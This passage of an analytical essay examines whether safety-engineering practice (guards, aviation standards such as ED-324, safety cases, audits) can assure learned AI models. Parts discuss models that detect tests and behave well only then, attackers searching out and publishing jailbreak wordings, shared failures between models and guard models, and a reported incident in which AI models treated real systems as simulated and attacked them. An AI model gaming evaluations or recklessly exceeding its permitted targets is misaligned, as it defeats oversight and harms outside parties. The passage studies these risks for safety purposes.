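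All of this also applies to conventional software, which was the subject of Butler and Finelli's 1993 analysis. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its reliability target. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise finds that testers cannot establish a low enough failure rate for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, guidance within IEC 61508 itself recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such reliability statistically.

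It would be unfair to reject AI because nobody can test it to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, since aviation accepts conventional software without that statistical proof. But aviation does so because engineers can read the code, trace it to requirements and explain why it works. Developers of learned models lack that source of confidence, so they have to rely more on test results.

### Guards and the independence problem

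When safety engineers cannot assure a component, they try to make the system depend on it less. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes surrounding AI components with less complex systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. Such a system can act as a guard, checking the model's outputs at runtime and blocking unsafe ones. Because the guard can be ordinary software with a written specification, DO-178C or IEC 61508 can apply to it in full.

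Take a delivery drone that a learned model steers and that must stay out of an airport's airspace. Suppose the model would cross the boundary on one flight in 10,000. The guard is a short program that compares the drone's position with a map and makes it land before it crosses. Suppose the guard fails on one demand in 10,000. The probability that the drone enters the airspace on a given flight is:

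P(model fails) × P(guard fails, given that the model has failed)

If the two failures are independent, the second term is 10⁻⁴ and the product is 10⁻⁸. Testers would need 300 million clean flights to show 10⁻⁸ for the whole drone. They could support each separate figure with 30,000 trials, though they would lose some confidence when combining the two.

Suppose the model and the guard get the drone's position from the same satellite receiver, and a bad reading causes one in ten of the model's errors. In those cases the guard calculates that the drone is somewhere safe and does nothing. The second term rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1, and the product rises a thousandfold to about 10⁻⁵, although neither component has become less reliable on its own. Shared failures also accounted for most of the risk in the paired shutdown valves.

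Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov write in *Mitigating potential deviations* that how much a diverse second component helps depends mainly on how correlated its failures are with those of the first. They report that backup systems in the 2003 North American blackout failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were not diverse. Butler and Finelli found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, since testers would have to wait for joint failures that almost never happen. A separate position sensor for the guard would remove one known cause of joint failure, but others could remain.

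A guard also needs a property that it can check. The drone's guard has one, because position and boundary are both numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where a result is hard to produce but easy to check. A mathematical proof written in a formal language is an example, since a small conventional program can check each step regardless of how the model found the proof.

A short program can't check most of a chatbot's answers. It can't decide, for example, whether medical advice is sound or whether a sympathetic reply will encourage a delusion, so the guard has to be another learned model. If its training data resemble the first model's, the two may well make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby accept AI-based guards where no other kind will work, but want them to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the models they check. Showing that a guard is more reliable involves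 the same difficulties as testing the original model.

Scale makes the target stricter. A guard that catches 99% of the 100,000 daily failures still lets 1,000 through. If it also blocks 1% of harmless answers, it blocks about 10 million a day, and the developer will be under pressure to loosen it. The drone can land when its guard intervenes, but a person who needs urgent medical advice may come to harm if the chatbot refuses to answer. For narrow products with a checkable limit and a safe way to stop, guards are the strongest reply to the misfit argument, but they do much less for open-ended conversation.

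### Misuse and test awareness

Assurance levels grade the harm that a failure could cause, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some of the harm from a general-purpose model may come from its capabilities. Without malfunctioning, a model could give a terrorist accurate instructions for making a biological weapon or help a criminal by finding a real flaw in a hospital's software.

Safety engineers already plan for adversaries as well as accidents. Britain's National Protective Security Authority publishes guidance on security-informed safety, which combines the two fields under the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers can define the attackers that a system must withstand, much as they define the largest tsunami it must survive. These methods still fit chatbots imperfectly, because a saboteur attacks a chemical plant to make it malfunction,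 while a malicious user may want a chatbot to work exactly as built. The hazard analysis for a chatbot would have to treat helpfulness as a source of hazards and refusal as a safety function.

The rule of three also doesn't hold against attackers, because it assumes that inputs arrive at random, as they do in ordinary use, while an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures. By the same arithmetic that testers use, if a refusal mechanism fails once in 10,000 varied attempts, somebody who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. Because the failure is systematic, the attacker can publish the successful wording and others can use it against every copy of the model.

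A model that recognises tests would cause a deeper problem. Suppose it detects 99% of them and behaves perfectly when it does, but otherwise causes harm once in 1,000 uses. It would fail to detect about 300 of 30,000 trials. There is a 74% chance that it would pass all 300, so the testers would probably see no failures and report an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ on the rate of harm, when the real rate is ten times higher. A larger test set would help only if the extra tests were hard to recognise.

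Conventional software can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and to control pollution fully only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor models in real use and make tests harder to distinguish from it. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the code, where an inspector with access could have found it. Training might produce such behaviour in a model without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet inspect the weights with the same confidence. A conventional guard such as the drone's geofence helps because it works the same way whether or not the model has detected a test.

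### The pace of change

Certification applies to a fixed design. For machine learning in aircraft, EASA expects an impact analysis after any change to the hardware or software on which the model runs, and Bezzecchi and colleagues note that earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Both EASA and the FAA are starting with models that stop learning before they enter service. A frontier developer may retrain a model several times a year. Each version is a new design, so 30,000 failure-free trials of the old version do not establish a bound for the new one. Ziosi and colleagues add that the aims of risk management may have to change as a model gains capabilities, although existing frameworks tend to set them early.

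Complaints about delay are older than frontier AI. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) acknowledged that people see traditional assurance as costly and as slowing innovation, and proposed making it more rigorous, continuous and incremental. If engineers have set out each claim with its supporting evidence, they can find the claims that a change affects and leave the rest alone. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby reported that a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had shown that tools could add new evidence to such arguments automatically, though some of the tools were immature.

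Buhl and colleagues would build expected changes into the safety case. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvements from better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training, and argues that the model would still be safe. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must write a new case. This works only if the developer can forecast capabilities, and a sudden jump could take the model past the allowances before anyone noticed.

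Automation can rerun tests and update documents within days, but it helps less with hazard analysis, which still needs human skill and experience. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis even harder than writing good safety requirements. If it takes longer than the interval between models, a regulator could make developers wait to release the next one, as aircraft makers already wait for type certification.

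## What attempts to adapt them have shown

Standards committees, regulators, AI developers and auditors have all tried to adapt safety engineering to learned models. Their experience bears on whether a rigorous development process can justify trust in learned behaviour, whether anyone can assess a model apart from a particular use, and who sets the risk threshold and checks that a developer has met it. The two sides disagree on all three questions.

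### Rigorous process and learned behaviour

Aviation has gone further than most industries in rewriting its rules. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, formed a joint committee on AI. SAE International describes the 2021 gap analysis as groundwork for a future means of compliance. Besides the problems with tracing and coverage, the committee was concerned that gaps in training data could cause unintended behaviour, and it expected difficulty combining models whose performance is probabilistic with conventional systems that behave predictably.

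The committee then drafted a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer above it for the "machine learning constituent", which means one or more models together with the data processing they need. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the steps. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, they would go roughly like this:

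1. Engineers carry out the usual hazard assessment. If it calls for a level above C, they cannot use the draft at all.
2. They write requirements for the constituent, such as how often it must find the runway and in what weather.
3. They collect and label images, check their quality and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
4. They build and train the model.
5. They verify the datasets and the trained model against the requirements.
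6. They install the model on the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C for software and its counterpart DO-254 for hardware, and confirm that it still performs as it did after training.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. The draft adds a second V for the model, so the committee calls the whole process W-shaped. Both the committee and EASA call the new part "learning assurance". It is meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process.

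Some of these errors are easy to find without understanding the network. If the requirements include snow and none of the images show any, an engineer can see the gap by inspecting the data. The final step deals with an error that DO-178C would miss. Engineers may round a model's weights to fit it onto a small computer, and this can make the model worse even if the software team implements the rounded weights perfectly. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers cannot detect such a loss by checking the software alone and must look for it in the integrated system.

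However, good data do not determine what a network learns from them. The runway detector might have learned to look for approach lights, and would then fail at an airport where they were off. The FAA's main concern about the draft is that it emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them. They would cover:

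- how closely its outputs match the correct ones;
- the error to expect in use, and the statistical confidence in that figure;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover all valid inputs;
- what the model does both inside and outside its operational design domain.

The FAA accepts DO-178C, which relies heavily on process, for conventional code, but it wants more direct evidence about the product for learned models. The committee largely agrees, since its presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The draft starts with the hazard assessment and derives the required performance from the needs of the whole system. Without that, the presentation's phrase would invite Khlaaf's objection that performance is not safety.

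The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and it will go no higher than level C. The committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. It has also left information security and human factors to separate work. A typical chatbot is outside this scope because its developer trains it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The committee plans to cover that technique in a second edition.

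Even this narrow standard is late. The first ballot of SAE members ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from 1 August to mid-September. At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027. A committee that has worked for seven years on small, fixed models would struggle to keep up with developers who retrain theirs several times a year.

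Regulators have acted ahead of the committee. The FAA approved a one-off means of compliance for Collins Aerospace's altitude adviser, and EASA has used special conditions for its early applicants. EASA is also writing its own rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposal, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to come later. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses as of September, and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

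In June, EASA (2026) also released a non-binding draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that work with no person present. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, says the draft admits large language models under strict limits on how critical their function may be. It says the draft excludes artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system that could do any task) because no one can currently certify it. These positions are consistent because EASA could consider a language model for one defined job in an aircraft without judging everything else the model can do.

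The same essay describes two changes to the older logic. One uses the operational design domain in place of tracing. Engineers who cannot show which requirement produced an output can still show that it arose in conditions the developer had planned for. This is weaker evidence because the domain only defines where the software should work, whereas a trace helps explain why it acts as it does.

EASA's other proposed change is to lower the assurance level by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A collision-warning model that prevented many accidents might then need less assurance than its worst failure would otherwise require. The reasoning is sensible, since people also die when a useful system is refused. But the developer would have to measure the benefit well enough to justify the lower level, and early estimates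 would come from limited experience in service.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. The corresponding document for industrial systems is ISO/IEC TS 22440, which addresses AI and functional safety, the field of IEC 61508. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems. The slides highlight an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TS 22440 and ED-324 all deal with AI that performs a function within a larger system, and none of them offers a way to approve a general-purpose model for release to the public.

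### Assessing a model apart from its use

Aviation regulators still tie approval to a specific use. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what task a system supports, which decisions it may influence and what it should not be used for. Evidence counts only if it shows that the system performs its intended function in its declared domain.

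Under EASA's treatment of software tools, the evidence a tool needs can depend on how people use its output. If they fully and independently verify the output, the tool may need no qualification. If they rely on it in a safety-related activity without checking it, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Engineers who use a language model to draft test cases and check every one might need little evidence about the model itself. If they used the same model to determine whether the tests had passed, and nobody reviewed the results, they would need a great deal. Assessing the model alone would therefore not be enough to establish how much evidence they need.

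Buhl and colleagues' 2024 proposal for frontier safety cases starts instead with a model that anyone can use and an argument that it lacks catastrophic capabilities. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the risk thresholds and context of use that give it meaning. This criticism applies less to the proposal's example, which includes a numerical threshold and states who has access, though "anyone with a free account" gives little detail about the environment in which the model will be used.

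Researchers at the University of York, a centre of work on safety cases, have taken a position between the two. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues propose an argument meant to be balanced, integrated and grounded. Balanced means treating safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness; integrated means joining the social and technical parts of the case; and grounded means keeping to established safety practice, including attention to context and effort in proportion to risk. They apply the argument to frontier models as well as narrow ones, so they don't accept that general-purpose models are beyond the reach of a safety case, but they insist on looking at the whole system.

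Feakins, Habli and Morgan make a related criticism of safety cases written by alignment researchers. They think these cases borrow from safety assurance but have significant limitations. They rework existing safety case sketches on deceptive models and weapons capabilities to show what safety assurance can add.

One way to combine these positions is to divide the work. A hospital that wants a chatbot to sort patients by urgency could use the developer's evidence about dangerous capabilities and known failures, then add its own evidence about its patients, its staff and what happens when the chatbot is wrong. Neither the developer nor the hospital could write the other's part. This division would answer much of Khlaaf and West's objection, provided that somebody was responsible for connecting the two parts.

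A case built around products would still miss harm that occurs before a model becomes part of a product. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that the tests were a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

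The misconfiguration is the sort of fault ordinary hazard analysis looks for. An analyst would ask what happens if a model with instructions to attack has a route to real systems, and would probably add a second barrier, such as a guard that blocks traffic to any address outside the test network. Like the drone's guard, it would not depend on the model correctly identifying its surroundings. Khlaaf's view that ordinary security engineering would have limited such attacks is convincing in this case.

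The models' own conduct is harder to fit. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged this conduct misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A hazard analysis could have listed "the model treats a real system as simulated", but the analyst would have had little basis for estimating how often this would happen, and no component to replace if it happened too often.

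The testers' mistaken belief that the network was isolated also weakened two safeguards. Because of it, they left the connection open and told the models that nothing was real. A model's caution could have been a second barrier if the isolation failed, but the instructions gave it a reason not to be cautious. Safety engineers would recognise this as a shared failure, like the satellite receiver that gives wrong data to both the drone and its guard.

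None of these models was serving a customer at the time, so an operational design domain for a finished product would not have prevented the harm. Khlaaf's method could still apply if developers treated testing as a separate use, with permitted targets, a defined network and conditions for stopping. Aviation does something similar with experimental aircraft, which fly under restrictions before anyone certifies the design. The incidents support assessing each use, but the first assessment must come well before release.

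### Setting the threshold and checking it

Checking what happens inside a company requires access the public does not have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, such as model internals, training records and staff interviews. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also cover models used only inside the company, so they are relevant to the test incidents.

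The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on the company's word and can assess its risks more broadly. It is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
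- **AAL-3** takes fewer of the company's claims for granted and extends further across its systems and organisation. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

Despite the similar name, an AAL describes how much confidence an audit can support, while a SIL sets a target that affects how engineers build a safety function. Auditors at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a model is dangerous, and a harmless model might never have had more than an AAL-1 audit. A customer who read "level 4" as a mark of safety would be seriously mistaken.

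Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with its own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. The closest parallel in the older standards is the independent checking that DO-178C requires for some objectives, but the match is loose because DO-178C specifies what the checker must confirm. Where no regulation sets a risk threshold, auditors may have only the company's threshold to apply, which would not meet Khlaaf and West's demand for publicly set thresholds. Auditors could report that the company had kept its promises, but the public would still not know whether those promises were strict enough.

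Brundage and colleagues propose rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and the industry, and companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, as one already does for auditors of American public companies, and the government would approve its standards. These rules would be stricter than ISO 26262's, which allow an in-house assessor.

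The proposal also handles change better than type certification, which approves a design that an airline can rely on for years. A conclusion about a chatbot might last only weeks, so each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer held. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occurred, and use automated monitoring for the rest.

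Developers can refuse voluntary audits. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed into law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, so developers and auditors have little more than a year to prepare. If AAL-3 is still not achievable by then, auditors will have to trust much of what the companies tell them.
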